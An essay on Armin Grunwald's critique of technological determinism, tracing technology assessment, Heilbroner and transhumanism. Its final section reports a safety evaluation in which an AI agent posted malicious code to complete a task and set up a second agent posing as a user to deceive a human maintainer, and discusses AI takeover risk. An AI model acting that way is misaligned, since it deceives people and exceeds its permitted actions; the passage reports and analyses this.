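# Armin Grunwald's critique of technological determinism in debates on digitalization and AI

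## Technological determinism and the field of technology assessment

Armin Grunwald is a German physicist and philosopher who works in technology assessment (TA), which studies the possible consequences of technologies to inform decisions about them. He argues against technological determinism in the debate on digitalization, the change of work, politics and daily life through digital technology. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, that it dictates how society changes, or both.

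Since October 1999, Grunwald has headed the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, Germany's largest institute in the field. Since 2002, he has also headed the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which ITAS runs under a contract with parliament (TAB, 2025). He has held a chair in the philosophy and ethics of technology at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology since 2007. He still held all three posts in 2026 and will retire in 2027. He was a member of the German Ethics Council, a national advisory body, when it published its opinion on AI in 2023.

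Grunwald came to technology assessment indirectly. In Grunwald and Frigo's *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology* (2026), a long written interview with an ITAS colleague, he recalls a doctorate in theoretical physics that had nothing to do with technology. He then took a job in the software industry, working on luggage handling for a new airport, and calls the change a shock. While still writing software, he took up philosophy as a counterweight and read Horkheimer and Adorno, the German critics of the Enlightenment. In 1990, aged 30, he learned from his local newspaper that the Bundestag had founded an office for technology assessment, which he was running twelve years later. He credits the software job, more than physics, with making him think about technology, because he was watching a field change fast while helping to change it.

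### Two claims under one name

The sociologist Renate Mayntz (1992) describes technological determinism as the view that technology has an inner logic, so that outside influence can slow it down or speed it up but not change its direction, and that people can only adapt to its consequences. In "Technikdeterminismus oder Sozialdeterminismus", his chapter in Dolata and Werle's *Gesellschaft und die Macht der Technik* (2007), Grunwald separates this view into a claim about technology, that society does not and cannot determine its course, and a claim about society, that technology forces people and institutions to adjust.

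Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a city votes freely for cars over trams, then builds its homes, shops and workplaces far apart to suit them. Twenty years later, a resident without a car can hardly hold a job, so technology determines how people live there, even though nothing made the car's arrival inevitable. If instead engines improved everywhere along a single path, whatever any government wanted, but each city stayed free to ban cars from its streets, technology would follow its own logic without determining how people live.

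Scholars disagree about which claim should be called technological determinism. The historian David Edgerton, whose theses Assimakopoulos (2022) takes up in *Technological Determinism*, regards it as primarily a theory of society. The difference matters greatly for policy. If technology follows its own logic, a government can only forecast and prepare, which Grunwald calls a "prognostic imperative". If technology determines social change only once it is in place, the early choice of technology matters a great deal, because society will have to live with its effects.

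### Social constructivism and the middle view

Burkart Lutz gave a plenary lecture on the end of technological determinism at a German sociology congress in 1986. The lecture appeared in Lutz's *Technik und sozialer Wandel* (1987). Sociologists of technology were turning to social constructivism, the view that social groups, their interests and choices decide what form a technology takes. They produced many case studies of how engineers, firms and public bodies had bargained over a design until one version won. Meinolf Dierkes and colleagues even compared the guiding visions behind a technology to its genes.

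Grunwald calls the strong form of this view social determinism, and he points out that the evidence for it can also support technological determinism, depending on where one begins the history. If a few groups settle a design early on and it then becomes nearly impossible to change, everyone who arrives later faces a technology they cannot alter. Hans Dieter Hellige remarked in 1993 that determinism was returning "through the back door".

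Dolata and Werle, by contrast, argue in their introduction that sociologists had concentrated so hard on how people make technologies that they had largely overlooked how those technologies then affect industries and institutions. They treat technology as a human product that still has effects of its own, but they do not want to revive the old determinism.

Most researchers now accept some version of this middle view, in which technology and society shape each other. Grunwald (2019) writes in *Designing technology in the age of digitalization* that society acts on technology through regulation, incentives, competition and consumer demand, and that technology in turn has consequences for society. Arie Rip, who helped to develop a form of TA carried out alongside designers, adds in his chapter of the 2007 volume that social forces tend to dominate while a technology is young, but that the technology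 itself later constrains what people can do, as investments and habits build up around it. Economists and historians call this pattern path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later options easy and others very difficult.

Rip also observes that the choice between the two determinisms is never neutral, because naming a cause also assigns responsibility. People switch sides as it suits them. He quotes Jerry Ravetz: "Science takes credit for penicillin, but Society takes the blame for the Bomb."

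Grunwald goes much further in the interview, where he calls determinism "the ideology of the powerful". He says that people who fear AI will take control forget the companies that build it for their own business purposes, and so do not hold those companies responsible. He supports this partly with the claim that AI only calculates and has neither will nor intentions. His point about responsibility does not depend on that claim, because a company is responsible for a system it designs and sells, whatever one thinks is going on inside the system. How much control the company keeps over the system is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what the system can actually do.

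### From early warning to design

Technology assessment began in the US Congress in the 1970s, partly because of growing awareness of environmental damage. Its first institution was the Office of Technology Assessment. Grunwald is most interested in technologies that worked well but caused harm that appeared only after decades, such as asbestos and the chemicals behind the ozone hole.

The early assessors took technology's course as given. Their task was to warn politicians of side effects in time to prevent the damage or compensate for it. The German name for the field, *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (estimating the consequences of technology), still implies that technology comes first and society then deals with the results.

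Critics in the 1980s found this too passive. Petermann, in *Weg von TA*, collects some of their labels, including "reactive TA" and a German pun that roughly means research on consequences that had no consequences. Constructivism gave the critics an alternative. If groups with interests decide how a technology is designed, then assessors can bring knowledge and other interests into the process while the design can still change. Rip and others built constructive TA on this idea. Its practitioners study how a technology is developing and help the people involved to influence it earlier and more productively.

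The two-stage account is a little too simple. Grunwald dates the turn to the 1980s in his 2019 paper, but in the 2007 chapter he writes that the idea of shaping technology entered the debate in the 1990s. Probably the theory came first and the practice followed some years later. Petermann notes that the critics of the 1980s were reviving complaints from the 1970s. Herbert Paschen, whom Grunwald cites for the old approach, had titled his 1975 essay "Technology Assessment as a Participatory and Argumentative Process".

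The new task did not replace the old one. Technology assessment now covers advice to policymakers, public dialogue and work inside engineering projects. Grunwald suspects that the engineering work is the largest part, if it includes every engineer who assesses a product's lifetime environmental impact.

Grunwald calls the newer ambition *Gestaltung* (shaping), which means deliberately steering technology by values and social goals rather than adapting to it. He supports it but distrusts some of its advocates. In 2007 he quoted the sociologist Johannes Weyer's hope that technologies negotiated with their future users would have far fewer unintended effects, and he saw in it a return of an earlier generation's planning optimism. In the interview he makes a similar complaint about methods that build ethical values into a product at the design stage. He thinks they are better than designing for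 the market alone, but that they contain "some relicts of determinism" because they assume that a good design settles how people will use the product, even though users keep finding purposes that no designer had in mind.

### The 2007 chapter

Grunwald's most careful treatment of determinism from before the digital debate starts with the question of why scholars' positions on it kept shifting. Technology assessment (TA) and related scholarship leaned towards technological determinism in the 1970s and towards social determinism in the 1990s. By 2007 they were moving partly back, as globalization and disagreement over values made technology look harder to shape. Grunwald prefers to explain these shifts by changes in how scholars looked at the matter, rather than by real changes in causal relations or by research approaching the truth through successive corrections.

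Grunwald argues that observation cannot decide between the two determinisms. Both are claims about technology and society in general, while the evidence comes from studies of particular technologies. Scholars have to interpret these cases to reach a general claim, and their interpretation supplies part of the conclusion. Grunwald treats both determinisms as patterns of perception, which he says are loosely comparable to Kant's forms of intuition. They are useful for raising questions but misleading when people mistake them for descriptions of how things are.

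This seems too strong. No number of cases could prove that society never influences the course of technology, but one clear case in which it did would refute the claim. Grunwald might answer that no case is clear, since the back-door reading is always possible. Yet in 2019 he reports, with evident agreement, that social scientists generally consider determinism false on empirical and theoretical grounds. If determinism is a pattern of perception, evidence can hardly refute it. The two texts are consistent only if they are about different claims. Evidence can refute the strict claim that laws of technical progress operate without engineers' knowledge, but it cannot settle the looser question of whether technology or society generally dominates.

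Grunwald leaves it to empirical research to determine how far developers' intentions shape a technology's consequences. He draws on a distinction between two relations to the future from his 2000 book on the possibilities and limits of social shaping, *Technik für die Gesellschaft von morgen* ("Technology for Tomorrow's Society"). Developers work towards a future they imagine and try to guess what users will want, but the finished technology becomes part of a future that nobody planned.

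Medieval cathedrals are Grunwald's extreme case. Their builders had religious hopes and no chance of seeing the work completed, and today the buildings serve the tourist industry. Grunwald warns against concluding that intentions have no lasting effect, and many cathedrals do still hold services. Nuclear power is a more instructive example. A closed network of experts from science, industry and politics planned it and at first got what it wanted. Public opposition then grew to a scale that the planners had not foreseen. That opposition was itself a consequence of the technology, and it changed the conditions for later projects, including the search for a place to store the waste.

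### Why advice needs a partly open future

Technology assessment (TA) can help people choose between options only if the course of technology and its effects are partly fixed and partly open. If both were completely fixed, a study could help a parliament prepare for what was coming, but not choose between options. If nothing were fixed, there would be no consequences to study and no grounds for preferring one option over another. TA's methods reflect this; for example, an analyst who writes scenarios holds some large trends constant and varies the decisions that people could take within them.

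Grunwald concludes in 2007 that every technology assessment study should state what it treats as fixed, what it treats as open, and why. Hidden determinism conceals options that exist. Hidden optimism is also harmful because it leads people into efforts that fail and frustrate them. Determinism can also become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because readers who believe that nothing can be done will do nothing. Grunwald later used this argument against talk of a digital "tsunami".

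In the interview, Grunwald compares technology assessors to mapmakers. They draw several routes into the future and describe what each would cost and whom it would benefit, and politicians choose among them. TAB therefore gives the Bundestag options rather than categorical recommendations. Grunwald considers this subversive because presenting a second option reveals the claim that "there is no alternative" as the position of an interested party.

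TA's need for an open future is not evidence that the future is open, and Grunwald, as head of two TA institutions, has a stake in the answer. He comes close to admitting the logical point in 2007, where he treats confidence that technology can be shaped as something people must bring to the work in order to act at all. He also assumes that arguments influence politics. He knows that some will find this too idealistic and replies that arguments do make a difference, again and again. TA may also leave some options unexamined. TAB can take on a study only if the parliamentary groups on its supervising committee agree, and Grunwald concedes more generally that institutes inside "the system" may censor themselves, for instance about the goal of unlimited economic growth.

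The best-known challenge to technology assessment (TA) is the dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. People can still change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is too hard to change. Grunwald replies that real assessments nearly always fall between too early and too late, and that each stage calls for its own methods. Some twenty to twenty-five years ago, when parliamentarians asked about nanotechnology, TA researchers had no data for a risk assessment, so they examined the visions and concepts in circulation. Assessors can now test the environmental effects of actual nanotechnology products.

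This is a fair answer for technologies that take twenty years to mature, but it depends on a middle stage long enough for analysis and public deliberation. Grunwald recognizes this difficulty. If digital tools and global competition keep shortening the cycle of innovation, he says, assessment could always come too late, and that would be "the ultimate victory of technology determinism". He presents this as a danger, not a forecast, but it means that on his own account the openness of the future depends partly on how fast technology moves, and that a society could lose that openness.

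## 2018 and 2019: the case against digitalization as a natural event

By 2018, Grunwald thought that social scientists considered determinism refuted, but that it was still common almost everywhere else, including in the media, in business and often among engineers. That July, he submitted a paper against it to a journal for production engineers. The paper opens with a "plea against technology determinism", whose central passage comes from his academic book *Technology Assessment in Practice and Theory*. He made many of the same points for general readers in *Der unterlegene Mensch* (2019), whose title his institute translates as "The inferior human being".

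### The tsunami metaphor

The plea starts from a way of talking. Managers, scientists and politicians like to compare digitalization to a tsunami or an earthquake, and Grunwald finds three messages in the comparison:

1. Society cannot deliberately influence the technical development, which arrives like an event governed by natural laws.
2. It arrives so fast that any attempt to influence it will fail, and so will any attempt to escape it.
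3. It will devastate economies, companies or the labor market unless people prepare, for example through education or through incentives to adapt.

Only the claim about natural laws is determinism in the strict sense. Change that people cause can still be very fast, and it can still bankrupt a company that ignores it. The call to prepare also leaves people plenty to do, such as retraining workers and laying cables, but it gives them no say in what is coming. Early technology assessors had accepted much the same role.

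Grunwald suspects that the metaphor is useful to some of its users, because "declaring something as determined excludes questions of possible alternatives". A company that presents its product as inevitable does not have to defend the design. He says only that there might be such an intention and names no manager who had it, and even proof of the motive would not show that the claim of inevitability is false.

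The description of digitalization as a natural event also has an innocent explanation. The owner of a mid-sized machine-tool firm cannot influence where the software industry is heading, so for that owner the change does come from outside. But it is a mistake to apply the same description to a whole society, which can influence the change through its parliament, courts and research budget.

### People write the code

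Grunwald counters the metaphor with what he calls simple facts. Humans write every line of source code, and they build the hardware or program the machines that build it. They invent the robots, the search engines and the platforms' business models. Most of these people work in companies, public authorities or secret services, where they pursue their own values and interests and follow a corporate strategy, political requirements or military considerations. These all influence the direction of the technology. He concludes that digitalization would develop differently if people with other values and interests could design it, or at least help to design it.

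Few would dispute that people make the technology and have interests. The argument's last step is doubtful, because many deliberate decisions about technology could add up to a course that nobody decided on. In the same way, German speakers choose their own words, but nobody chooses how German grammar will change over the next century. The argument therefore refutes the idea of laws that operate independently of engineers' decisions, but it does not establish that anyone controls the course of technology, or that different engineers would have produced a different result.

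The statement about source code is also outdated. AI systems now write a lot of software, and no engineer writes out the behavior of a trained model line by line. Grunwald partly allowed for this in the popular book, where he remarks that digital technology cannot produce itself, "at least not yet". His argument can still hold as long as people set the goals, pay for the training and decide what to release, but it gets weaker the less those people can predict about the systems they release.

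Grunwald writes that there is no such thing as *the* digitalization, only a space of possibilities, and that which of them becomes real depends on decisions made in companies, parliaments, regulatory agencies, research funding bodies and laboratories. This also gives ethics a role, because comparing options by their effect on privacy, fairness or civil rights makes sense only if there are several options. It remains unclear how large the space is, and competition and concentrated economic power may make it much smaller than the phrase suggests.

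### How the belief could fulfil itself

Grunwald argues that the false belief that digitalization is like a natural event is harmful because it can come true if people act on it. He takes the idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy from a 1948 essay by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton, whose best-known example is a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumor that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. In the same way, if most people believe that digitalization will arrive like a tsunami and prepare for one, it will arrive like one, because nobody will have pursued the alternatives.

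In the bank example, the depositors' belief makes itself true only if the bank was sound. If it was insolvent all along, they were right from the start. Likewise, the belief that nobody can steer digitalization makes itself true only if it stops people from attempting something that would have worked. If a parliament drops a bill on the use of personal data because its members think regulation is hopeless, the belief caused the failure if the bill would have changed what companies do. But the members gave up nothing if the companies would have moved their servers abroad and carried on.

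The argument assumes that people can shape digitalization, so it cannot prove that they can. It does show what they lose through fatalism wherever shaping it is possible. Grunwald could also have made more of the fact that even a failed attempt reveals a real limit, which people who never try cannot tell from an imagined one.

A prophecy can also come true because people act on it. A government that subsidizes broadband, puts laptops in schools and pays companies to automate is helping to cause the change it says it must prepare for. Grunwald mentions such preparation only in passing, but it may be the more common mechanism, since people who see digitalization as a tsunami rarely do nothing. Neither case would prove determinism correct, because a society that gave up or hurried to adapt could still have done otherwise.

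Grunwald says everyday determinism is "probably" widespread but cites no survey. How many people hold this belief, and how often it has changed a decision, are empirical questions.

In *Technology assessment in practice and theory*, a review of the academic book for the journal *TATuP*, Fisher (2019) admires the book, especially its frank admission that TA can make matters more complex by including more people. But Fisher thinks its commitment to rational argument may be too idealistic, and doubts that really good arguments can outweigh social perceptions and acceptance in what Fisher calls the "post-truth era". The tsunami metaphor is an awkward case for Grunwald in this respect. He suspects that some people repeat it because it serves their interests, and if they do, showing them that it is false will not make them stop.

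### What is open in a self-driving car

Grunwald cites networked factories, care robots and self-driving cars as examples of technologies that still need shaping. The cars best illustrate the kinds of decisions he means. When he wrote, some vehicles could change lanes on their own, and several countries had set up test areas for more automated ones.

The cars could replace private cars one for one or become part of a system that mixes private and public transport. Transport companies will settle some of this through the services they offer, and cities and governments can influence it through what they permit and pay for.

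Another is the handover of control from the car to the driver. In 2017, an ethics commission of the German transport ministry asked for an interface that always makes clear whether the human or the system is responsible, and for a stored record of how the two divided control. Engineers have to build that interface, but a legislature has to decide who is liable when the handover goes wrong. Full automation would remove the handover, since the person in the car would never have to drive.

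Grunwald also points out that road traffic involves more than following rules. People constantly negotiate, for instance when a driver waves a pedestrian across, and an automated car may not recognize the wave. Either engineers have to build cars that cope with people as they are, or people have to behave in ways the cars can interpret. He asks whether such "automation-compliant behavior" should become a principle of regulation. This bears on the dispute over determinism because a parliament that requires pedestrians to adapt is making a choice, even though the rule may look like a technical necessity a few years later.

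Finally, in some accidents every available action will hurt someone. A human driver reacts in an instant, and most people regard the result as a tragedy, but a programmed car needs a criterion in advance. Philosophers have long discussed such cases as the trolley problem. Grunwald insists that humans must set the criterion and cannot pass responsibility for life and death to the machine, though he leaves open which humans should set it.

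The example of self-driving cars supports Grunwald's claim that there are alternatives, but it shows less about who gets to choose among them. A legislature could decide most of these questions, but if it waits, the manufacturers' development departments will decide them by default. All of the questions also concern how self-driving cars should work, not whether to have them at all.

Grunwald's other two cases raise similar problems. In the networked factory, someone has to decide whether workers adapt to the machines or the machines to workers. Patients may be helpless if a care robot fails, so he wants patients, relatives and nursing staff to take part early in the design.

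### Three methods for shaping technology

Grunwald proposes three methods for this work, including technology assessment itself and value sensitive design, which turns values into technical requirements. Practitioners of value sensitive design identify the users and other people affected, ask what they consider important, translate the answers into specifications, resolve conflicts between them and check the finished system. In a self-driving car, a record of who was in control would serve accountability but also document the driver's behavior, so a design team would have to weigh accountability against privacy.

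The third method is responsible research and innovation (RRI), which combines technology assessment with ethics and social research on how innovation happens. Its advocates want to shape innovations in their social setting, not just devices, and to intervene in projects rather than observe them. Fisher, who has worked in this tradition, complains that the academic book does not acknowledge how much its central idea, making technology policy more reflective, owes to RRI and its forerunners.

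One reason Grunwald wants values in the design of software is that software increasingly does the work of social institutions. It can enforce rules automatically and make them technically impossible to break. A driver can ignore a speed limit on a sign, but not one built into the engine control. Grunwald notes that such rules have no democratic legitimacy when a global corporation writes them.

All three methods can help developers who want to take other people's values into account, but only law, public pressure, or customers willing to go elsewhere can compel those who don't.

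### Worry, fear and dependence

Grunwald is less confident in *Der unterlegene Mensch* than in the paper. In the book's foreword, he describes himself as an optimist, or at least a calm person, but says he too is worried. He can imagine that technology assessment, ethics, an active civil society and clever regulation might not be enough to keep technology on a humane path.

He then distinguishes worry, which shakes people out of their routine and makes them act, from fear, which paralyzes them like a rabbit staring at a snake until the snake eats it. *The inferior human being* (2018), ITAS's notice of the book, describes the book's aim as turning concern about digitalization into "hands-on commitment" instead of "passive fatalism".

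The distinction supports the self-fulfilling argument, since fear would be one way the belief stops people from acting. But it oversimplifies the psychology. Fear surely played some part in the German protests against nuclear power, which were far from passive. Grunwald is sorting feelings by what they lead to, and it would be simpler to say that people act on a danger when they think action could help.

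Grunwald also finds this fatalism among decision-makers. He writes that politicians and business leaders mostly see the road to the digital future as a one-way street, with only the ranking of the competitors still uncertain. Governments measure progress by smartphones per head, the length of the broadband network and the number of laptops in schools. Some people want children to learn programming in kindergarten. Anyone who falls behind can expect warnings of lost prosperity.

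Grunwald asks whether society could still reverse course if something went badly wrong. Engineers long worked by trial and error and repaired the damage afterwards. But Germany was finding it hard to give up nuclear power and much harder to give up oil, coal and gas. He expects dependence on digital technology to be even stronger. Nobody can now switch off the internet without ruining the world economy, so people have to look after it for their own sake.

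Grunwald illustrates this with a simplified version of Hegel's master and servant. The servant does everything for the master, who gradually forgets how to do what life requires. The master comes to depend on the servant and has to keep him content, which makes the servant the real master. Grunwald says this is dangerous because nobody notices the reversal while it is happening. He asks, without answering, whether people have already become technology's servants.

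This seems to conflict with the paper's idea of a space full of alternatives, because some of the alternatives are already gone. The two positions are compatible given the distinction Grunwald drew in 2007 between determinism about a technology's origin and determinism about its effects. He rejects the first and accepts much of the second. People were free to build the internet differently, or not at all, but now that it exists they have to organize much of their lives around it.

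The image of servitude still goes too far, because people can depend on a technology and have a great deal of say over how it works. No city can switch off its water supply, yet cities decide who owns the waterworks and what the water costs. Grunwald's warning about timing is more persuasive. If there may be a point of no return, relying on trial and error is grossly negligent, and the important decisions come early.

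### Heilbroner's evidence for a fixed sequence

The arguments so far address determinism as a slogan, but scholars have made better arguments for it. One of the best known comes from the American economist Robert Heilbroner, whose essay *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) asks whether technology develops in a fixed order and whether it then imposes a social order. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) reprinted the essay, which had by then become a classic of the debate.

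Heilbroner believes that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". No society can reach the steam mill before the hand mill, or nuclear power before electricity. He offers three pieces of evidence:

- **Simultaneous invention.** Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that inventors are working along a common frontier of knowledge.
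- **No leaps.** Most advances turn out to be small steps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700.
- **Predictability.** Many scientists would be willing to say in general terms what technology will be capable of in 25 or even 50 years.

The pattern arises because engineers cannot build what nobody yet understands or what industry cannot manufacture. Hero of Alexandria had a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one required workshops that could cast large iron cylinders accurately, and James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton still struggled to make the piston fit. Heilbroner calls the evidence suggestive and the idea worth investigating, but does not claim to have proved anything.

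Simultaneous invention is the main difficulty for Grunwald's argument that technology has human makers. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Both had interests and plans, as the argument requires. Yet if Bell had given up, someone else would still have invented the telephone, probably in the same year. The fact that people make technology matters much less if someone else would have made nearly the same thing.

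Grunwald can answer in part that inventors who arrive at the same result usually share the same knowledge and much the same incentives, so their agreement does not show what people with different aims would have built. Heilbroner concedes a lot here, since he applies his sequence only to societies that want to develop such technology and accepts that rewards and public policy influence where it advances. France and then England introduced interchangeable parts, but the system did not last in either country because it lacked government interest or market demand. It succeeded in the United States, which had government support, expensive labor and no guild traditions.

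Failed technologies are weaker evidence against a fixed sequence than they first appear. The blog post *technological inevitability* (2008), which criticizes determinism, cites the water mill in the ancient world and the Betamax video format. But water mills spread later, and Betamax lost to another kind of video cassette. Grunwald gives better examples in *Der unterlegene Mensch*: the supersonic airliner Concorde, the German magnetic train Transrapid, which went from testing to a museum, and forecasts from around 1990 of factories in orbit after 2000. In the 1950s people thought about atomic cars, trains and aircraft, and West Germany later built an atomic freighter, the *Otto Hahn*. These cases count against confident prediction and show that a society can abandon a technology that works. They do not refute the sequence, because Heilbroner claimed only that nuclear power must come after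 electricity, not that every country must keep it.

Heilbroner and Grunwald are mostly discussing different levels of detail. Heilbroner's constraints may explain why computers came after electrical engineering and why several groups were building them at once, but they do not determine whether a search engine is funded by advertising or whether pedestrians must adapt to automated cars. Grunwald's reply works well at that finer level. It leaves open whether a society can stop or greatly delay a general capability that many groups with similar knowledge and incentives are approaching at the same time. His statement that nothing indicates any regularities behind technical advance is too strong, since constraints on knowledge and manufacturing can produce regularities without any hidden law.

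Heilbroner settles for a "soft determinism" about the social effects of machines. In his view, a technology requires certain skills and a certain organization of work, but it does not determine the political system. His example is the Soviet Union, which ran a similar industrial base without capitalists. He expected computers to bring technicians and bureaucrats under any regime. Grunwald could accept most of this, since he also thinks technology has consequences for society.

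The end of Heilbroner's essay is harder for Grunwald to answer, because it explains why technology seems like a tsunami without attributing this to a false belief. Heilbroner argues that under a market system, prices and profits largely decide which inventions spread, so people experience technology as an impersonal force even though they produce it themselves. He therefore sees determinism as a problem specific to a period when technical change has been unleashed but the means of guiding it are still rudimentary. He writes that it will remain a problem until the public has far more control over technology than it had in 1967. On this account, technology would still seem like an outside force even if people dropped the tsunami metaphor, because they would still lack the institutions to direct it.

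## 2019 to 2024: against promises of salvation and expectations of doom

In an evening lecture at the Catholic Academy in Bavaria on 9 July 2019, Grunwald discussed people who expect machines to replace humanity and look forward to it. He thinks they make the same mistake as people who see digitalization as a danger and compare it to a tsunami.

### Technology as the goal of history

*Digitale Aufrüstung des Gehirns* (2020) starts from the ordinary view that technology is a means to ends people set, such as health, comfort or easier work. In recent decades, the American futurist Ray Kurzweil, some Silicon Valley visionaries and the transhumanists have reversed this view. They see a perfect technical civilization as the goal of history. The transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. Some of these thinkers even expect the perfect civilization to redeem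 people from the defects of being human. Grunwald therefore calls their view eschatological, a term that refers to the theological doctrine of the last things.

Some of these visions involve upgrading people with chips that back up memories, a chip on the optic nerve that records everything a person sees, and extra limbs controlled directly by the brain. Grunwald thinks such devices raise ordinary ethical questions, because they would still serve human purposes. He objects when transhumanists treat them as the first steps in humanity's gradual abdication.

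Other visionaries expect people to be replaced by AI rather than upgraded. They tell stories about a digital teacher who talks to thirty pupils at once, each about something different, or a digital judge who knows every file in legal history. In another story, the Bundestag gives a machine some ethical guidelines, and the machine works out the best possible law in seconds. Grunwald finds the same reasoning in all of them: algorithms already do many things better than people and keep improving, so they will soon do everything better, and then people should step down.

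Grunwald replies that every technology is better than people at something, since otherwise nobody would need it. He compares the claim that the future belongs to digital technology because it is better to saying that the future belongs to the spade because it digs better than a hand. The comparison is weak because a spade still needs someone to dig with it, while the visionaries are talking about machines that do the whole job.

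### Comparing people with machines

Grunwald's better argument is about how these stories portray people. The human teachers, judges and politicians in them are moody, lazy, tired or corrupt, while the algorithms are objective and cannot be bribed. He admits that people often do fail in these ways, but says it is a mistake to compare people and machines on one list of performance figures, as if they were two cars. Anyone who does this has already decided to treat people as machines, and people will do worse in the comparison.

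Grunwald grants that machines may well win every such comparison one day. His position is therefore sturdier than most criticism of AI from 2019, because no new test result can refute it. It rests on the claim that the comparison makes no sense in some parts of life. A judge, for example, has to weigh rules to do justice to a particular case, not just carry them out. Love, trust and solidarity are other examples.

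Grunwald doesn't keep to this consistently. He also says that digital technology cannot debate the meaning of justice or come up with visions of the future, which are claims about performance. Language models now produce both kinds of text, whether or not they understand it. He could have argued instead that a defendant may be entitled to a judge who answers to other citizens for the verdict, even if a machine's verdicts are more consistent.

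Grunwald also concedes too much when he says the techno-optimists would be right if humans were only machines. Even if people were biological machines, it would not follow that better machines should replace them. People would still have interests, and doing a job badly does not take away a person's claim to go on living or to have a say.

His other objection to salvation through technology is historical. Two hundred years of technical progress have brought climate change and the loss of species along with the benefits, and anyone who promises paradise ought to explain how the unwanted effects will stop. He finds no such explanation and concludes that redemption through technology is an illusion, that technology remains a means, and that digital technology is therefore no competitor to humanity. But he adds that people have to share this view, and he wants churches to help spread it. His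 conclusion is therefore partly a demand, since it would hardly matter how many people agreed if technology remained a means whatever they believed.

### Why he treats hope and fear as one mistake

Early in the lecture, Grunwald mentions that some people fear technology will replace humanity and others hope it will. Both groups expect this to happen, and neither asks who is building the technology, for what purpose, or whether someone could build it differently. They then see nothing left to decide or prevent, so their belief can help to fulfil itself in the way he had described in 2018.

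In *Understanding the Digital Transformation*, published in the first issue of the journal *Philosophy & Digitality*, Grunwald (2024) distinguishes digitalization as a process, which researchers can observe, from digitalization as a narrative, which is partly visionary and partly fatalistic. Transhumanism is one expression of this narrative. Another is "digital determinism", a diagnosis he takes from a 2016 book by the philosopher Mainzer. Digital determinists demand that society make itself "fit for digitalization".

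The charge of determinism fits some transhumanists badly. Grunwald reports that they regard technical enhancement as almost a duty, and that others call for humanity's abolition and want to work towards it. Nobody has a duty to bring about something that will happen anyway. Perhaps they believe, as many Marxists believed about the revolution, that history has a direction but people must help it along. Or they may think that several futures are possible and prefer this one. In that case Grunwald can still object to their low opinion of people, but he can't call them determinists.

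Grunwald also does not object to every utopia, as his reply to Luciano Floridi shows. In the essay "The Green and the Blue", Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information, proposed a new basis for politics. He argues that a society consists of relations rather than individuals stuck together like Lego bricks, and ends with a 69-paragraph "constitution" for a "mature information society". Grunwald rejects a good deal of this in *The information society*. He says that relations have no human rights and cannot vote, and that information comes up in only five of the 69 paragraphs. But he defends Floridi against the charge of being naive, because people need ideas of how things ought to be if they are to do more than accept what exists. A utopia that people can choose to pursue presupposes an open future, unlike one that is supposed to arrive by itself.

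Grunwald finds it striking that Floridi hardly mentions power, and then only political power. Grunwald is thinking of the power of the companies that make the software. He wants to show that picturing digitalization as an unstoppable high-speed train is "ideology", because it distracts from these companies.

Yet he also agrees with Floridi that the media look for individuals to blame and overlook systems. After the financial crisis of 2008, he says, they blamed greedy bankers and ignored the incentives in the financial system. His own account of digitalization could lead to the same mistake, because a critic who names the companies and their interests may still miss the competition that would push different managers towards much the same decisions.

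### A warning can be a conditional forecast

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI could object that Grunwald wrongly groups them with the fatalists. The American researcher Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, is a good test case, although he was not replying to Grunwald. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years.

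Christiano attached conditions to this statement, which on its own sounds like the expectation of doom that Grunwald criticizes. Wells (2026) quotes the lecture at greater length in *Driverless*. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover in those three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will lower that chance by sharply slowing development, and he says people should be working "incredibly hard" to avoid a takeover. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he estimates the risk for the next year at about 10%, and significantly higher if developers proceed at full speed without precautions.

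Christiano gives different probabilities for the outcome depending on whether developers race or slow down, so he cannot think it is settled. That difference is why he speaks. He is no more a fatalist than a doctor who tells a smoker the odds of lung cancer in the hope that the patient will quit.

A subtler charge of determinism rests on Renate Mayntz's definition, under which a determinist can accept that people change the speed of technology, but not its direction. Much of what Christiano recommends concerns speed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him on the laboratories' work on better algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now". But he wants the pause to last until the laboratories can protect their models and research from theft. He also thinks that better grading of models during training will help for the next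 few generations, though he gives no single approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. So he believes that how people build these systems matters too.

Grunwald's worry applies better to how such warnings reach the public. Christiano says that the risk remains "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies, and the closer it is to the risk without them, the less his listeners can do. He also told the room, unconditionally, that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in it. This claim became the headline of Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. A reader who sees only the headline may well give up. Grunwald has no data on whether such warnings paralyze more people than they mobilize.

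Wilkins (2026) makes a different objection in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*. Christiano had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation that September, and Wilkins asks why anyone who believes such things would not be ripping the wires out of the walls. Joining the board could be a mistake, but a fatalist would be unlikely to do it. When he joined, Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

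Grunwald and Christiano disagree mainly about what kind of thing could take control. In the lecture, Grunwald says that algorithms and robots do not think, act or decide. They run programs, which people describe in language that belongs to human beings. Christiano's example comes from the UK AI Security Institute's safety evaluation of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Field, a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public software platform to complete a task. It then set up a second agent that posed as a user of the product to persuade the human maintainer that the request was reasonable. Even if one describes all of this as a program running, the maintainer is still deceived.

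Grunwald's point about language therefore helps settle that the people who built and ran the system are responsible, but it doesn't make the system less dangerous. Christiano's definition of a takeover requires that people who tried to stop the AI systems would fail. If that happened, nobody could use the technology as a means, even if Grunwald still described it that way.

### Is the lecture fair to Bostrom?

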